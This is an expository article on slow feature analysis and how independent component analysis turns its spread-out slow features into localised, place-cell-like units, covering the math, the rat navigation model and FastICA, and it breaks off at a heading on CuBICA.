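# Independent component analysis as a step that turns slow visual features into localised, readable units

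## Slow features, and why they are hard to read one at a time

Slow feature analysis (SFA) is an unsupervised learning method, so it needs no labelled data. From a signal that changes over time, such as video, it learns functions whose outputs, called slow features, change as slowly as possible. Laurenz Wiskott introduced the method in 1998, and Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow feature analysis*, used it to build a simple model of the visual system whose outputs could learn to stay stable when an object moved, changed size or rotated. Slow features often carry basic facts about a scene, such as where an observer is or which way it faces, but each one responds across the whole range of the quantity it encodes. Independent component analysis (ICA) can recombine them into units that each respond mostly to a single place, direction or view.

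The pairing of the two methods comes from a model of how rats know where they are. Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007), in *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*, let a simulated rat wander through a virtual room with textured walls and recorded what it would see. Each image spans 320 degrees around the rat and 40 degrees vertically, at one colour pixel per degree. With three colour values per pixel, that makes 38,400 numbers per frame. The room itself never changes, though, so three numbers settle what the image looks like: two coordinates for the rat's position and one angle for its heading. Together these make up the rat's configuration. If the walls differ enough from one another, the reverse also holds, and a single image is enough to work out the configuration. (When several walls had the same or similar textures, the results got worse, as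 one would expect.)

So some function maps the 38,400 pixel values back to position and heading. This function is hard to find without being given the rat's location.

### The slowness principle

The speed of change helps separate the rat's heading from the pixel values. As the rat turns its head, the edges of the wall textures sweep across each pixel and make it flicker, while the heading changes gradually. Escalante-B. and Wiskott (2012), in *Slow Feature Analysis*, a review of technical applications, give the example of someone looking at a zebra. Receptors in the eye switch between black and white whenever the eyes move, yet the zebra is still there. Wiskott (2003), in *Slow Feature Analysis*, a mathematical treatment of the method, writes that our surroundings change on a scale of several seconds and single receptors on a much shorter one.

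The slowness principle is the assumption that slowly varying quantities hidden in a fast signal probably describe the world that produced it. Geoffrey Hinton described the idea in 1989, and Peter Földiák and Graeme Mitchison published early learning rules based on it in 1991. The principle is a heuristic, and the slowest quantity in a scene may not be a useful one. Franzius and colleagues point out that outdoors it might be the direction of the sunlight. In a static virtual room, only the rat's position and heading change, which makes the room a favourable test case.

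### The optimisation problem

Write $x(t)$ for the input at time $t$, here the list of pixel values, and $y_j(t) = g_j(x(t))$ for the output of the $j$-th function. SFA looks for functions $g_j$ that make the delta value

$$\Delta(y_j) = \langle \dot{y}_j^2 \rangle_t$$

as small as possible, where the dot stands for the rate of change and the angle brackets for an average over time. The outputs must also satisfy three constraints:

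$$\langle y_j \rangle_t = 0 \ \text{(zero mean)}, \qquad \langle y_j^2 \rangle_t = 1 \ \text{(unit variance)}, \qquad \langle y_i y_j \rangle_t = 0 \ \text{for } i < j \ \text{(decorrelation)}.$$

The delta value is the mean squared rate of change, so a small value means a slow signal. Wiskott converts it into a number of oscillations to make it easier to picture, using $\eta = \frac{D}{2\pi}\sqrt{\Delta}$, where $D$ is the length of the recording. A sine wave that completes $n$ full cycles in that time has $\eta = n$. Doubling the number of cycles therefore quadruples the delta value.

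Without the unit-variance constraint, the slowest output would be a constant, which carries no information. Multiplying any output by 0.1 reduces its delta value by a factor of 100, so shrinking the output to a constant would bring the delta value to zero. The decorrelation constraint stops the second function from copying the first, and it also puts the features in order. Sprekeler, Zito and Wiskott (2014) note in *An Extension of Slow Feature Analysis for Nonlinear Blind Source Separation* that this constraint is asymmetric, since $g_1$ is the slowest function available, while $g_2$ is only the slowest among those whose output is uncorrelated with that of $g_1$.

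Berkes and Wiskott (2003), in *Slow feature analysis yields a rich repertoire of complex cell properties*, say that the zero-mean constraint is there only for convenience. Schüler, Seabrook and Wiskott (2025), in *Slow Feature Analysis on Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior*, work out what happens without it. The constant output $y = 1$ satisfies $\langle y^2 \rangle_t = 1$ and has a delta value of zero, so it becomes the first feature and wastes one output. Every later feature must be uncorrelated with this constant in the sense of the third formula, which forces that feature's mean to zero anyway.

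Some recent work loosens the constraints of unit variance and decorrelation. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version for training neural networks that adds penalties for violating these constraints to the slowness term, so the network satisfies them only approximately. Schüler and Wiskott (2025), in *Slow Feature Analysis as Variational Inference Objective*, argue that requiring the features to reconstruct the input can play a comparable role. Constant features would reconstruct the input poorly, and redundant ones would waste limited space.

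Each SFA function $g_j$ receives the input at one instant only, so SFA cannot smooth its input over time, although this is a common misunderstanding. Averaging over the last few seconds (low-pass filtering) would also produce a slow signal, but that signal would lag behind events and lose everything that happened quickly. The order of the frames matters during training, when SFA compares candidate functions by how slowly their outputs vary. After training, a single image is enough to compute every slow feature, so shuffling a set of photographs of the room would not change the system's response to any of them.

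### The algorithm

For a fixed, finite family of candidate functions, the problem can be solved exactly in four steps. *Slow Feature Analysis (SFA)*, an introductory page from the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, illustrates them with a point that moves quickly back and forth along a parabola while the parabola drifts slowly up and down. The input is the point's two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the slow quantity is the height of the parabola. In the simplest case that height equals $x_2 - x_1^2$, which no weighted sum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ can reproduce.

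1. Expand the input nonlinearly. The usual choice is to take all the inputs together with all their squares and pairwise products, and to subtract the mean from each. The two coordinates become five signals: $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_1^2$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_2^2$. The height of the parabola is now an ordinary weighted sum, so the rest of the work is linear.
2. Whiten the expanded signals, that is, transform them linearly so that they have unit variance in every direction and no correlations. Any set of perpendicular directions now yields outputs that meet all three constraints.
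3. Take the difference between each time point and the next, as an approximation to the rate of change.
4. Find the perpendicular directions along which these differences have the least variance (strictly, the smallest mean square). Principal component analysis, a standard method for ordering directions by variance, does this. The direction with the smallest value gives the slowest feature, the next smallest the second slowest, and so on.

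Once the data are white, the constraints require only that the axes stay perpendicular, so the only remaining choice is a rotation. SFA uses the rotation that sorts the outputs by slowness. Other rotations would satisfy the constraints equally well, so ICA can later use a different one.

Berkes and Wiskott write the same computation as one equation. If $z$ is the expanded signal, $A = \langle \dot z \dot z^T \rangle_t$ and $B = \langle z z^T \rangle_t$, then the weights $w_j$ of the slow features solve $A w_j = \lambda_j B w_j$, and each $\lambda_j$ is the delta value of its feature. This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, which standard software solves directly. There is no gradual training that could get stuck halfway, and the result is the true optimum within the chosen family of functions. A family that is too small may not contain the quantity of interest, and one that is too large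 can fit accidents of the training data. Researchers still use SFA because it is well understood. *Parameter inference from a non-stationary unknown process* (2026) picks it from several methods for extracting slow components partly for this reason.

### Stacking layers to handle images

This method is impractical for whole images. An image with 38,400 pixels produces about 737 million signals when the squares and pairwise products of the pixel values are added to the values themselves, and the amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of signals. The solution is to split the image into small patches, run SFA on each, and feed the resulting features into further rounds of SFA that cover larger and larger areas.

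Franzius and colleagues use three layers of SFA nodes. The first is a 7 by 63 grid covering the image, in which each node receives a patch of 10 by 10 pixels that partly overlaps its neighbours' patches. The second has 2 by 15 nodes, each receiving the outputs of a block of 3 by 8 first-layer nodes. The third is a single node that receives all the outputs of the second layer. Every node applies linear SFA to reduce the number of signals, expands the result quadratically, adds a little noise, applies linear SFA again, and clips values beyond ±4. Because each layer squares and multiplies the outputs of the one below, the three layers together can represent polynomials of up to the eighth degree in the pixel values, although each node computes polynomials of at most the second degree in its own inputs.

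The researchers trained the network from the bottom up, using 100,000 frames per layer. To save time, they trained one node per layer on input from all positions and copied it across the grid. They also trained the lower two layers only once and reused them in every experiment, retraining only the top when the room or the rat's way of moving changed.

Each node is optimal for its own input, but stacking nodes does not guarantee that the features at the top are the slowest the whole network could compute, because a lower node may discard information that a higher one needs. Escalante-B. and Wiskott report that stacking works well in practice, and suggest that this is because simple visual features mostly occupy small areas, so processing the image in patches loses little. The evidence is stronger for the rat, where Franzius and colleagues mathematically derived the ideal slow features of a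 rectangular room and found that the features at the top of their network were close to the prediction.

### What a readable unit would look like

Slow features can be compared with the firing patterns of cells in the brain. Place cells, which John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported in the rat hippocampus in 1971, fire when the animal is at a particular spot. In open spaces, they do so mostly regardless of where the animal is looking. Head-direction cells fire when the head points in a certain direction, wherever the animal is. Spatial-view cells, found in primates, fire when the animal looks at a certain part of its surroundings, from any position. Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fire at many spots that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor.

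An experimenter can tell roughly where a rat is from the firing of one place cell, but the firing of one grid cell is consistent with many locations. Two distinct properties account for this difference.

A unit is sparse if it stays near its resting value for most inputs and responds strongly to a few. Sparseness is usually measured by excess kurtosis, which is $\langle y^4 \rangle - 3$ after the output $y$ has been shifted and scaled to zero mean and unit variance. The fourth power gives great weight to rare, large values, and subtracting 3 makes the result zero for a Gaussian (bell curve) distribution. A sine wave, which spends much of its time near its extremes, scores −1.5. A unit that is fully on for 5 per cent of inputs and off for the rest scores about 15.

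Kurtosis does not measure localisation, because it ignores where the responses fall. A unit that fires in two opposite corners of a room can have the same kurtosis as one that fires in a single patch of the same total area. A unit is localised if its strong responses fall in one connected region of configurations. *From Grids to Places* (Franzius, Vollgraf and Wiskott, 2007) offers a workable test, which is to mark every location where the unit reaches at least half its maximum activity and count the separate areas. One area means a single peak. A response that climbs steadily from one wall to the opposite one also passes, even though its area above half maximum can take up half the room. A unit therefore has to be both localised and sparse to identify a place.

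### Why one slow feature does not name a place

The value of a single slow feature usually doesn't identify one place. When the simulated rat turned quickly relative to its walking speed, the slowest feature rose smoothly from the south wall to the north wall and hardly changed from east to west, so a middling value places the rat only somewhere on a line across the whole width of the room. The next feature varied in much the same way at right angles to the first. Later features rose and fell repeatedly across the floor, somewhat like grid cells but in a rectangular pattern, so one value fits several separate places. The sign of a feature is also arbitrary, because reversing it leaves the delta value unchanged. A high value may therefore mean north in one training run and south in the next.

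Lange, Engelhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Brain-Inspired Representations Improve RL Performance on Visual Navigation Tasks*, used stacked SFA to process images for agents that learn to navigate by trial and error. They call its representations interpretable because these encode an agent's location and heading. That is a fair description of the features taken together, since the north–south and east–west features jointly determine a position. But a single output is much less informative to someone who inspects it without the others, or without knowing in advance which quantities to look for. Schönfeld and Wiskott (2013) found the same limitation in *RatLab*, a software package that lets other researchers run the rat model. The SFA output already maps each image to location information, but place fields, the compact patches of floor in which a place cell fires, appear only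 after ICA rotates that output.

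## Why each slow feature spreads over the whole range it encodes

A feature that responds in only one corner of the room has to rise and fall over a short distance, so its output changes quickly whenever the rat crosses that corner. A feature that climbs from one wall to the opposite one can have the same variance with much shallower slopes, so it is slower. Franzius and colleagues made this idea precise with a theory that gives the shape and delta value of every slow feature from the rat's movements, without any images.

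### From images to configurations

In configuration $s$, the rat sees the image $x(s)$. If $s$ and $x(s)$ determine each other, any function of one is also a function of the other. SFA therefore solves the same problem whether its input is the image's 38,400 pixel values or the three numbers that specify the configuration.

This equivalence requires SFA to be able to choose any reasonably smooth function. *Understanding Slow Feature Analysis* (Sprekeler and Wiskott, 2008), which presents a more general version of the theory, shows how the equivalence fails otherwise. If SFA can use only weighted sums of its inputs, replacing one input by its cube changes the possible outputs and therefore the result. The rat network computes polynomials of limited degree, so it can only approach the ideal that the theory describes.

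The chain rule of calculus now splits the speed of an output into two parts:

$$\dot y = \nabla g(s) \cdot v .$$

Here $\nabla g$ is the slope of the function across configurations, and $v = \dot s$ is the rat's velocity, which includes its turning speed. The output changes quickly where the function is steep and the rat is moving fast in the steep direction. If the recording is long enough, an average over configurations can replace the average over time, and the delta value becomes

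$$\Delta(g) = \langle \nabla g^T K(s)\, \nabla g \rangle_s, \qquad K(s) = \langle v v^T \rangle_{v|s}.$$

The matrix $K(s)$ describes how fast and in which directions the rat typically moves when it is in configuration $s$. If the configuration is a single quantity, $K$ is the mean squared speed, and the delta value is the average of $K$ times the squared slope of the feature.

This formula shows how much localisation raises the delta value. Suppose the rat moves along a track of length $L$, visits every part equally and has the same typical speed throughout. Compare the half cosine $\cos(\pi s/L)$, which falls steadily from one end to the other, with a smooth bump (one cycle of a raised cosine) that covers a fifth of the track and is flat elsewhere. When both are shifted and scaled to zero mean and unit variance, the bump's delta value is about 38 times that of the half cosine. For a bump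 half as wide, the factor is about 143.

### Slow features as modes of a membrane

To find the best function, Franzius and colleagues use the calculus of variations, which optimises over whole functions instead of single numbers. The result involves an operator, a rule that turns one function into another:

$$\mathcal{D} g = -\frac{1}{p(s)}\, \nabla \cdot \big( p(s) K(s) \nabla g \big),$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability density of finding the rat in configuration $s$. For a single quantity with constant $p$ and $K$, this is just $-K g''$, the second derivative multiplied by $-K$. A function is an eigenfunction of $\mathcal{D}$ if the operator only multiplies it by a number, called its eigenvalue.

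Equations of this kind also describe a vibrating membrane, such as a drum skin. A membrane that covered the floor of the room, with edges free to move up and down, would have patterns of vibration, called modes, in which every point oscillates at the same frequency. Each mode corresponds to a slow feature, and the membrane's height at a point represents the feature's value there. Each of the theory's five theorems has a counterpart on the membrane.

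1. Every solution $g_j$ of the SFA problem satisfies a differential equation in which $\mathcal{D} g_j$ equals a weighted sum of a constant, $g_j$ itself and the earlier features. At the boundary it also satisfies $n^T K \nabla g_j = 0$, where $n$ points straight out of the room. In the simplest case, this means that the function levels off at the walls, as a membrane does when nothing holds its edge.
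2. The operator is self-adjoint, which means that $\langle f\, \mathcal{D}g \rangle_s = \langle g\, \mathcal{D}f \rangle_s$ for all functions that meet the boundary condition. It follows that $\mathcal{D}$ has a complete set of eigenfunctions, that their eigenvalues are real, and that the average product of any two different ones is zero. In the same way, any shape of the membrane is a sum of modes.
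3. Apart from the constant function, the eigenfunctions meet all three SFA constraints once they have the right scale. The constant corresponds to a membrane that moves up as a whole without bending.
4. The delta value of each eigenfunction is its eigenvalue. On the membrane, the eigenvalue is the square of the mode's frequency, so slow features correspond to low notes.
5. The eigenfunctions with the smallest eigenvalues other than zero solve the SFA problem.

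Sprekeler and Wiskott give a short argument for the last step. Write any candidate function as a sum of eigenfunctions, $g = \sum_i w_i g_i$. The unit-variance constraint requires $\sum_i w_i^2 = 1$, and the delta value is

$$\Delta(g) = \sum_i w_i^2 \Delta_i .$$

This is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it cannot be lower than the smallest one. The slowest feature is therefore the lowest non-constant mode. The next feature must be uncorrelated with the first, so its weight on that mode is zero and the best choice is the second-lowest mode, and so on.

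The eigenvalue equation also explains the spreading. For a single quantity with constant speed, it reads $-K g'' = \Delta\, g$, so the function $g$ bends back towards zero wherever it is nonzero, and bends more the further it is from zero. It therefore keeps oscillating to the end of the range. It cannot stay at zero along part of the track and rise somewhere else, because a solution whose value and slope are both zero at one point is zero everywhere. Sprekeler and Wiskott use a classical result to count the oscillations even when the speed varies. For a bounded quantity such as position along a track, the $i$-th non-constant eigenfunction crosses zero exactly $i$ times, and the first one rises or falls steadily from end to end.

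### The features of a rectangular room

Franzius and colleagues solve the equation for a room with sides $L_x$ and $L_y$. They assume that the rat visits all positions and headings equally often, that it moves equally fast along both sides, and that its velocities along the two sides and its turning velocity are uncorrelated. The slow features are then

$$g(x, y, \varphi) = c\, \cos\!\left(l\pi \frac{x}{L_x}\right) \cos\!\left(m\pi \frac{y}{L_y}\right) \times \begin{cases} \cos(k\varphi) \\ \sin(k\varphi) \end{cases}$$

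where $\varphi$ is the heading, $l$, $m$ and $k$ are whole numbers from zero upwards (but not all zero), and $c$ sets the variance to one. (The published formula has a sine in both rows, which must be a misprint, since it would make every feature that ignores heading equal to zero.) The numbers $l$ and $m$ count half-cycles across the room, and $k$ counts full cycles in one turn of the head. The delta values are

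$$\Delta = \pi^2 \langle v^2 \rangle \left( \frac{l^2}{L_x^2} + \frac{m^2}{L_y^2} \right) + \langle \omega^2 \rangle k^2,$$

where $v$ is the speed along one side and $\omega$ is the turning speed.

With $l = 1$ and the other two numbers at zero, the feature is a half cosine from wall to wall. With $l = 2$ and $m = 1$, it divides the floor into six blocks of alternating sign and reaches its maximum at three separate points.

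The features are products, and their delta values are sums, because position and heading vary independently. Sprekeler and Wiskott prove this for any set of statistically independent quantities, meaning quantities whose values and rates of change carry no information about one another. They also show that spreading does not require a uniform distribution. If the quantity follows a bell curve and fluctuates the same way forwards and backwards in time, the features are Hermite polynomials, a standard family that begins with a straight line, a parabola and a cubic. The slowest feature is then the quantity itself. Later ones oscillate in the middle and grow without limit towards the extremes, so they are no more localised than the cosines.

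### Turning speed against walking speed

The formula for the delta values has one term for position and one for heading, so their relative size decides which quantity SFA finds first. Franzius and colleagues define the relative rotational speed as

$$v_{\text{rel}} = \sqrt{ \frac{\langle (\omega / 2\pi)^2 \rangle}{\langle (v / L_x)^2 \rangle} },$$

which compares full turns per second with room lengths per second. In these units,

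$$\Delta = \frac{\pi^2 \langle v^2 \rangle}{L_x^2} \left( l^2 + \frac{L_x^2}{L_y^2}\, m^2 + 4 v_{\text{rel}}^2\, k^2 \right).$$

If $L_x$ is the longer side, the slowest position feature contributes 1 to the bracket and the slowest heading feature contributes $4v_{\text{rel}}^2$. Position comes first if $v_{\text{rel}}$ is above one half, and heading comes first if it is below.

The simulations used values far from this threshold. At $v_{\text{rel}} = 32$, the first heading feature has a bracket of 4,096, and more than 2,000 position features are slower than it in a room with sides in the ratio 3:2. A network that keeps only a few dozen slow features would therefore not encode heading. At $v_{\text{rel}} = 0.08$, twelve heading features come before the first feature that depends on position. Between these extremes, position features, heading features and products of the two can all appear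 early in the list, which makes mixed units possible after ICA.

Sprekeler and Wiskott compare $K$ to the surface tension of a membrane, which is high in directions where the input moves fast. Bending the membrane in a tight direction raises its vibration frequency, so the lowest-frequency modes, which correspond to the slowest features, stay flat in that direction and bend in the slack one. When the rat turns its head quickly, the tension is high along the heading axis, so the slow features become insensitive to heading.

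### Why heading comes in pairs, and why ties are arbitrary

After a full turn the rat faces the same way again, so a feature of heading must return to its starting value. A continuous feature therefore takes every value between its minimum and maximum at least twice during the turn, so no single feature can distinguish all headings. The sine and cosine of the heading together distinguish all headings, because they are the coordinates of a point on a circle.

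If the rat turns in the same manner whichever way it faces, the two are also equally slow. Rotating a heading feature by some angle $\varphi_0$ cannot change its delta value, and for a cosine the rotation gives

$$\cos\big(k(\varphi - \varphi_0)\big) = \cos(k\varphi_0)\cos(k\varphi) + \sin(k\varphi_0)\sin(k\varphi).$$

A rotation by a quarter of a cycle turns the cosine into the sine, and any other angle gives a mixture of the two. SFA does not favour any angle. It returns two features a quarter of a cycle apart, and where their peaks fall depends on chance details of the training data. Franzius and colleagues had to rotate their theoretical curves to line them up with the simulated ones.

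The same freedom exists whenever features are equally slow, which is called degeneracy. By the weighted-average formula, any unit-variance mixture of features with the same delta value also has that delta value. In a square room, the slowest features might therefore vary diagonally across the floor instead of parallel to the walls. In a 3:2 room, the two slowest position features have different delta values, but the feature with three half-cycles along the longer side ties exactly with the one that has two along the shorter side. Features can mix even without an exact tie, because noise and limited data blur small differences in slowness. When features mix, the data determine the space they span together but not the shape of each one.

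A small asymmetry in how the rat moves can make one of two equally slow features faster than the other. Franzius and colleagues also studied a long, narrow track on which the rat turns round mostly at the ends. If the rat also makes many quick head movements, the slow features can depend only on its position and on which end it is facing. These configurations form a loop, with the north-facing journey on one side and the south-facing journey on the other, so the features again come in sine and cosine pairs. The cosine has the same value for both directions, while the sine changes sign if the rat turns round in the middle of the track. Occasional turns there make the sine faster. In the simulation, the six slowest features were therefore almost independent of the direction the rat faced.

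### Finer oscillations near the walls

So far the rat's typical speed has been the same everywhere in the room. In practice it moves more slowly near a wall, and the simulation halves its velocity when its next step would take it outside. Franzius and colleagues estimate the effect with an approximation from quantum mechanics. For a single quantity, the features take the form

$$g(s) \approx \frac{A}{\sqrt[4]{p(s)^2 K(s)}} \cos\!\left( \int_{s_0}^{s} \sqrt{\frac{\Delta}{K(u)}}\, du \right),$$

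where $A$ is a constant and $s_0$ is a reference point. The local wavelength is $2\pi\sqrt{K/\Delta}$. Where the rat moves at half its usual speed, $K$ falls to a quarter and the wavelength halves. The feature packs more oscillations into the stretch where the rat is slow, and its output still changes at about the same rate over time.

The height of the oscillations is also lower where the rat spends more time or moves faster, so that each oscillation contributes the same share of the total variance. It does not drop to zero anywhere the rat goes, so uneven movement squeezes and stretches a slow feature without confining it to one place.

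After sparsification, a localised unit is a weighted sum of slow features, so finer oscillations allow it to have a smaller field. Because the oscillations are compressed near walls, place fields should be smaller there. They should also stretch out parallel to the wall if the animal runs faster along it than towards it. Researchers had already reported smaller fields near boundaries and crescent-shaped fields in a circular arena. The theory may explain these results, but this is weaker support than correctly predicting new ones. The approximation is least reliable for the slowest features, because it assumes that the oscillations are short compared with the distance over which the rat's speed changes.

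### The successor representation

The same wave patterns turn up in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. Peter Dayan introduced the successor representation in 1993 as a way to describe each place by where the agent is likely to go from there. Suppose there are finitely many places, and let $P_{ij}$ be the probability of stepping from place $i$ to place $j$. The successor representation is the matrix

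$$M = \sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty} \gamma^\tau P^\tau, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1 .$$

The entry $M_{ij}$ is the expected number of visits to $j$ by an agent that starts at $i$, where a visit $\tau$ steps ahead counts as $\gamma^\tau$ of a visit.

Seabrook and Wiskott (2025), in *What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?*, connect the two methods by giving SFA one input signal per place, equal to 1 when the agent is there and 0 otherwise. They measure slowness by $C_1$, the correlation between an output and its value one step later. For discrete time steps, $\Delta = 2(1 - C_1)$, so the slowest features have the highest $C_1$. For a very long random walk with the same statistics forwards and backwards in time, they prove that the slow features are the eigenvectors of $P$. A variant of SFA that adds up correlations over many time lags, discounted by $\gamma$,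 leads to $M$ instead. The two matrices have the same eigenvectors, and an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ under $P$ has eigenvalue $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ under $M$. If the walk's statistics differ between the two directions, SFA finds the features of an average of the walk and its reversal.

Seabrook and Wiskott tested this on a grid of 15 by 10 cells, where an agent took a million steps and was equally likely to stay put or to try any of the four neighbouring cells. The eigenvectors were products of cosines across the grid, like the features of the rectangular room, but the columns of the matrices were not. Each column of $P$ lists the probability of reaching one cell in a single step from each starting cell. Away from the walls, it contains 0.2 for that cell and its four neighbours and zero for all others. The columns of $P^\tau$ are wider and resemble two-dimensional bell curves.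 Those of $M$ have a sharper peak and widen as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Seabrook and Wiskott call all of these column patterns place-like, because the values are highest at one cell and fall steadily with distance from it.

These columns are not slow features, and no ICA is involved in producing them. They belong to the matrix whose eigenvectors are the slow features. For a walk that is the same in both directions of time, the relationship is

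$$M_{ij} = \pi_j \sum_n \frac{g_n(i)\, g_n(j)}{1 - \gamma \lambda_n},$$

where $\pi_j$ is the fraction of time the agent spends at place $j$ and $g_n(i)$ is the value of feature $n$ at place $i$, with the constant included as one of the features. The column for place $j$ is thus a sum of all the features, each weighted by its own value at $j$ and by a factor that is largest for the slowest ones. The terms reinforce one another near $j$ and largely cancel far away.

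ICA also forms weighted sums of slow features. When Franzius and colleagues applied it to 16 slow features, they obtained 16 units that were uncorrelated with one another. The grid, by contrast, has 150 columns, one for each cell already labelled in the input, and the columns for neighbouring cells overlap heavily. The pixels contain no place labels, so ICA has to find its weights, and with them each unit's location, from the statistics of the slow features.

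## What independent component analysis does to slow features

Researchers developed ICA to separate mixed signals. The tutorial *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) gives the example of two people speaking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on its distance from each speaker. The task is to recover the voices from the recordings without knowing the weights.

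### The mixing model

Write $r$ for the list of hidden signals, called sources, and $x$ for the list of observed ones. The ICA model is

$$x = H r,$$

where $H$ is an unknown matrix of mixing weights, usually with as many sources as observed signals. The model assumes that the sources are statistically independent, so that the value of one carries no information about the others. In terms of probability densities, $p(r_1, r_2) = p(r_1)\,p(r_2)$. It also requires that at most one source has a Gaussian distribution.

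Independence is a stronger condition than the lack of correlation that SFA imposes. For example, the two slowest features for a rat at position $s$ on a straight track of length $L$ are $y_1 = \sqrt{2}\cos\theta$ and $y_2 = \sqrt{2}\cos 2\theta$, where $\theta = \pi s/L$. They are uncorrelated, but $y_2 = \sqrt{2}\,(y_1^2 - 1)$, so the first feature completely determines the second.

Independent component analysis (ICA) models its inputs as mixtures of independent sources, which does not describe slow features well. The 16 slow features that Franzius and colleagues used for place cells depend almost entirely on the rat's two position coordinates, and 16 smooth functions of two coordinates cannot all be independent of one another, however they are recombined. Hyvärinen and Oja explain that in such a case the algorithm still finds the directions in which the data look least Gaussian, a search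 that statisticians already called projection pursuit. Franzius and colleagues accordingly describe ICA as a means of making the outputs sparse.

Wiskott had earlier suggested following SFA with ICA for a problem that suits the ICA model better. *Estimating Driving Forces of Nonstationary Time Series with Slow Feature Analysis* uses SFA to find a hidden quantity that slowly changes a system's behaviour. If several such quantities vary on similar time scales, SFA may return only mixtures of them. ICA might then separate the mixtures if the quantities are independent and at most one is Gaussian.

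### Whitening, then rotation

Most ICA algorithms first whiten the observed signals $x$ with a matrix $W$, which gives $y = Wx$, and then apply a rotation $Q$ to obtain the outputs $u = Qy$. If the sources have unit variance, they are white too, so they must be related to the whitened signals by a rotation. For $N$ signals, whitening therefore reduces the number of unknowns from $N^2$ to $N(N-1)/2$, one angle for each pair of axes. Hyvärinen and Oja remark that this solves about half of the problem.

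SFA has already whitened the slow features, so ICA only has to choose a rotation of them, which for 16 features means choosing 120 angles. Franzius and colleagues built their network in the MDP software toolbox. According to *Class CuBICANode*, the documentation for MDP's ICA routine, the routine whitens data only if necessary, and the user can declare in advance that the data are white.

The order of the slow features does not matter for ICA. In *Gradient-based Training of Slow Feature Analysis by Differentiable Approximate Whitening* (2018), a neural network learns slow features that are not sorted by slowness. The researchers then sorted them with a rotation to make the plots easier to compare with earlier results. ICA searches over all rotations, so this sorting does not change which solutions it can find.

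### Why non-Gaussianity guides the choice

Means, variances and correlations cannot distinguish one rotation of white data from another. If the data were Gaussian, nothing else could either, because a cloud of white Gaussian points looks the same from every angle. ICA therefore needs non-Gaussian data.

The central limit theorem suggests which rotation to choose. It states that, under certain conditions, a sum of independent variables moves closer to a Gaussian distribution as more of them are added. Mixtures should therefore look more Gaussian than their sources, and the least Gaussian directions should be the sources themselves. Kurtosis shows this exactly. If $u = q_1 r_1 + q_2 r_2$ with $q_1^2 + q_2^2 = 1$ and the sources are independent with unit variance, then

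$$\text{kurt}(u) = q_1^4\,\text{kurt}(r_1) + q_2^4\,\text{kurt}(r_2).$$

An equal mixture of two sources that each have a kurtosis of 15, for example, has a kurtosis of only 7.5.

There is also a justification from information theory that does not depend on the central limit theorem. Mutual information measures the total dependence among the outputs. It equals the sum of their individual entropies minus their joint entropy, where entropy measures how unpredictable a quantity is. A rotation leaves the joint entropy unchanged, so the only way to reduce the dependence is to reduce the individual entropies. Among all distributions with the same variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. Lowering the entropies therefore makes the outputs less Gaussian, and for white data

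$$I(u_1, \dots, u_N) = \text{constant} - \sum_i J(u_i).$$

Here $J$ is the negentropy, the amount by which an output's entropy is below that of a Gaussian with the same variance. *Dependence, Correlation and Gaussianity in Independent Component Analysis* (Cardoso, 2003) extends this relationship to outputs that may be correlated.

A non-Gaussian distribution can be flat, with negative excess kurtosis, as well as sparse. ICA algorithms commonly use the square or absolute value of kurtosis, so they can respond to either kind. Most slow features are flatter than a Gaussian. In the theoretical solution for a rectangular room, features that vary along only one side have an excess kurtosis of −1.5, and products of two cosines have −0.75. Excess kurtosis can never fall below −2 but has no upper limit, so if some combination of the features is strongly sparse, it scores far higher than any flat one.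 Sparse combinations of cosines tend to be localised, because the waves can all reinforce one another only in a small region.

### FastICA

Negentropy is hard to estimate, because it depends on the whole distribution of an output. Kurtosis is easy to compute, but a handful of extreme values can dominate it. FastICA, which Aapo Hyvärinen and Erkki Oja introduced in 1997, uses a compromise:

$$J(u) \propto \big( \langle G(u) \rangle - \langle G(\nu) \rangle \big)^2,$$

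where $\nu$ is a standard Gaussian variable and $G$ is a function that the user chooses. Such a measure of how good a rotation is goes by the name of contrast function. Choosing $G(u) = u^4$ gives back the squared kurtosis. A common alternative is $G(u) = \log\cosh u$, which grows more slowly and so gives less weight to extreme values.

To find one output $u = w^T y$, the algorithm adjusts the weight vector $w$ as follows.

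1. Start with a random $w$ of length one.
2. Compute $w^+ = \langle y\, g(u) \rangle - \langle g'(u) \rangle\, w$, where $g$ is the derivative of $G$ and $g'$ is the derivative of $g$.
3. Divide $w^+$ by its length, which restores unit variance, and use the result as the new $w$.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the old and new vectors point along the same line.

The update in step 2 comes from Newton's method, a standard way to solve equations. At the best $w$ of length one, the vector $\langle y\, g(u) \rangle$ must be parallel to $w$, since otherwise rotating $w$ slightly would improve the contrast. Newton's method normally requires inverting a large matrix at each step, but for white data that matrix is roughly a multiple of the identity, so dividing by a single number is enough.

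The effect is easiest to see with kurtosis, where $G(u) = u^4/4$ and the update becomes $w^+ = \langle y\, u^3 \rangle - 3w$. The first term averages the slow features $y$ over all frames, with each frame multiplied by the cube of the unit's response $u$. A few frames with a strong response therefore move $w$ towards their own feature values, and the unit responds to them more strongly in the next round.

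If the mixing model holds exactly, each step replaces the weight $q_i$ on source $i$ by $\text{kurt}(r_i)\, q_i^3$ and then rescales. If two sources have the same kurtosis and the smaller weight starts at 0.75 times the larger one, the ratio falls to 0.42 after one step, 0.075 after two and 0.0004 after three. This is why the algorithm is fast and needs no step size.

Units that start from different random vectors could all end up with the same component. FastICA prevents this by making the weight vectors perpendicular after every update. It can find the units one at a time, subtracting each new vector's projections onto the earlier ones. It can also update all the units together and replace their matrix $Q$ with $(QQ^T)^{-1/2} Q$, which gives no unit priority over the others. In both versions, the complete set of weight vectors forms a rotation.

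The speed guarantee assumes that the data follow the mixing model, which real data may not. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, applied FastICA to the internal activations of language models and found that a few components that converge slowly or oscillate can keep the algorithm from meeting its stopping rule even when most others have settled.

### CuBICA

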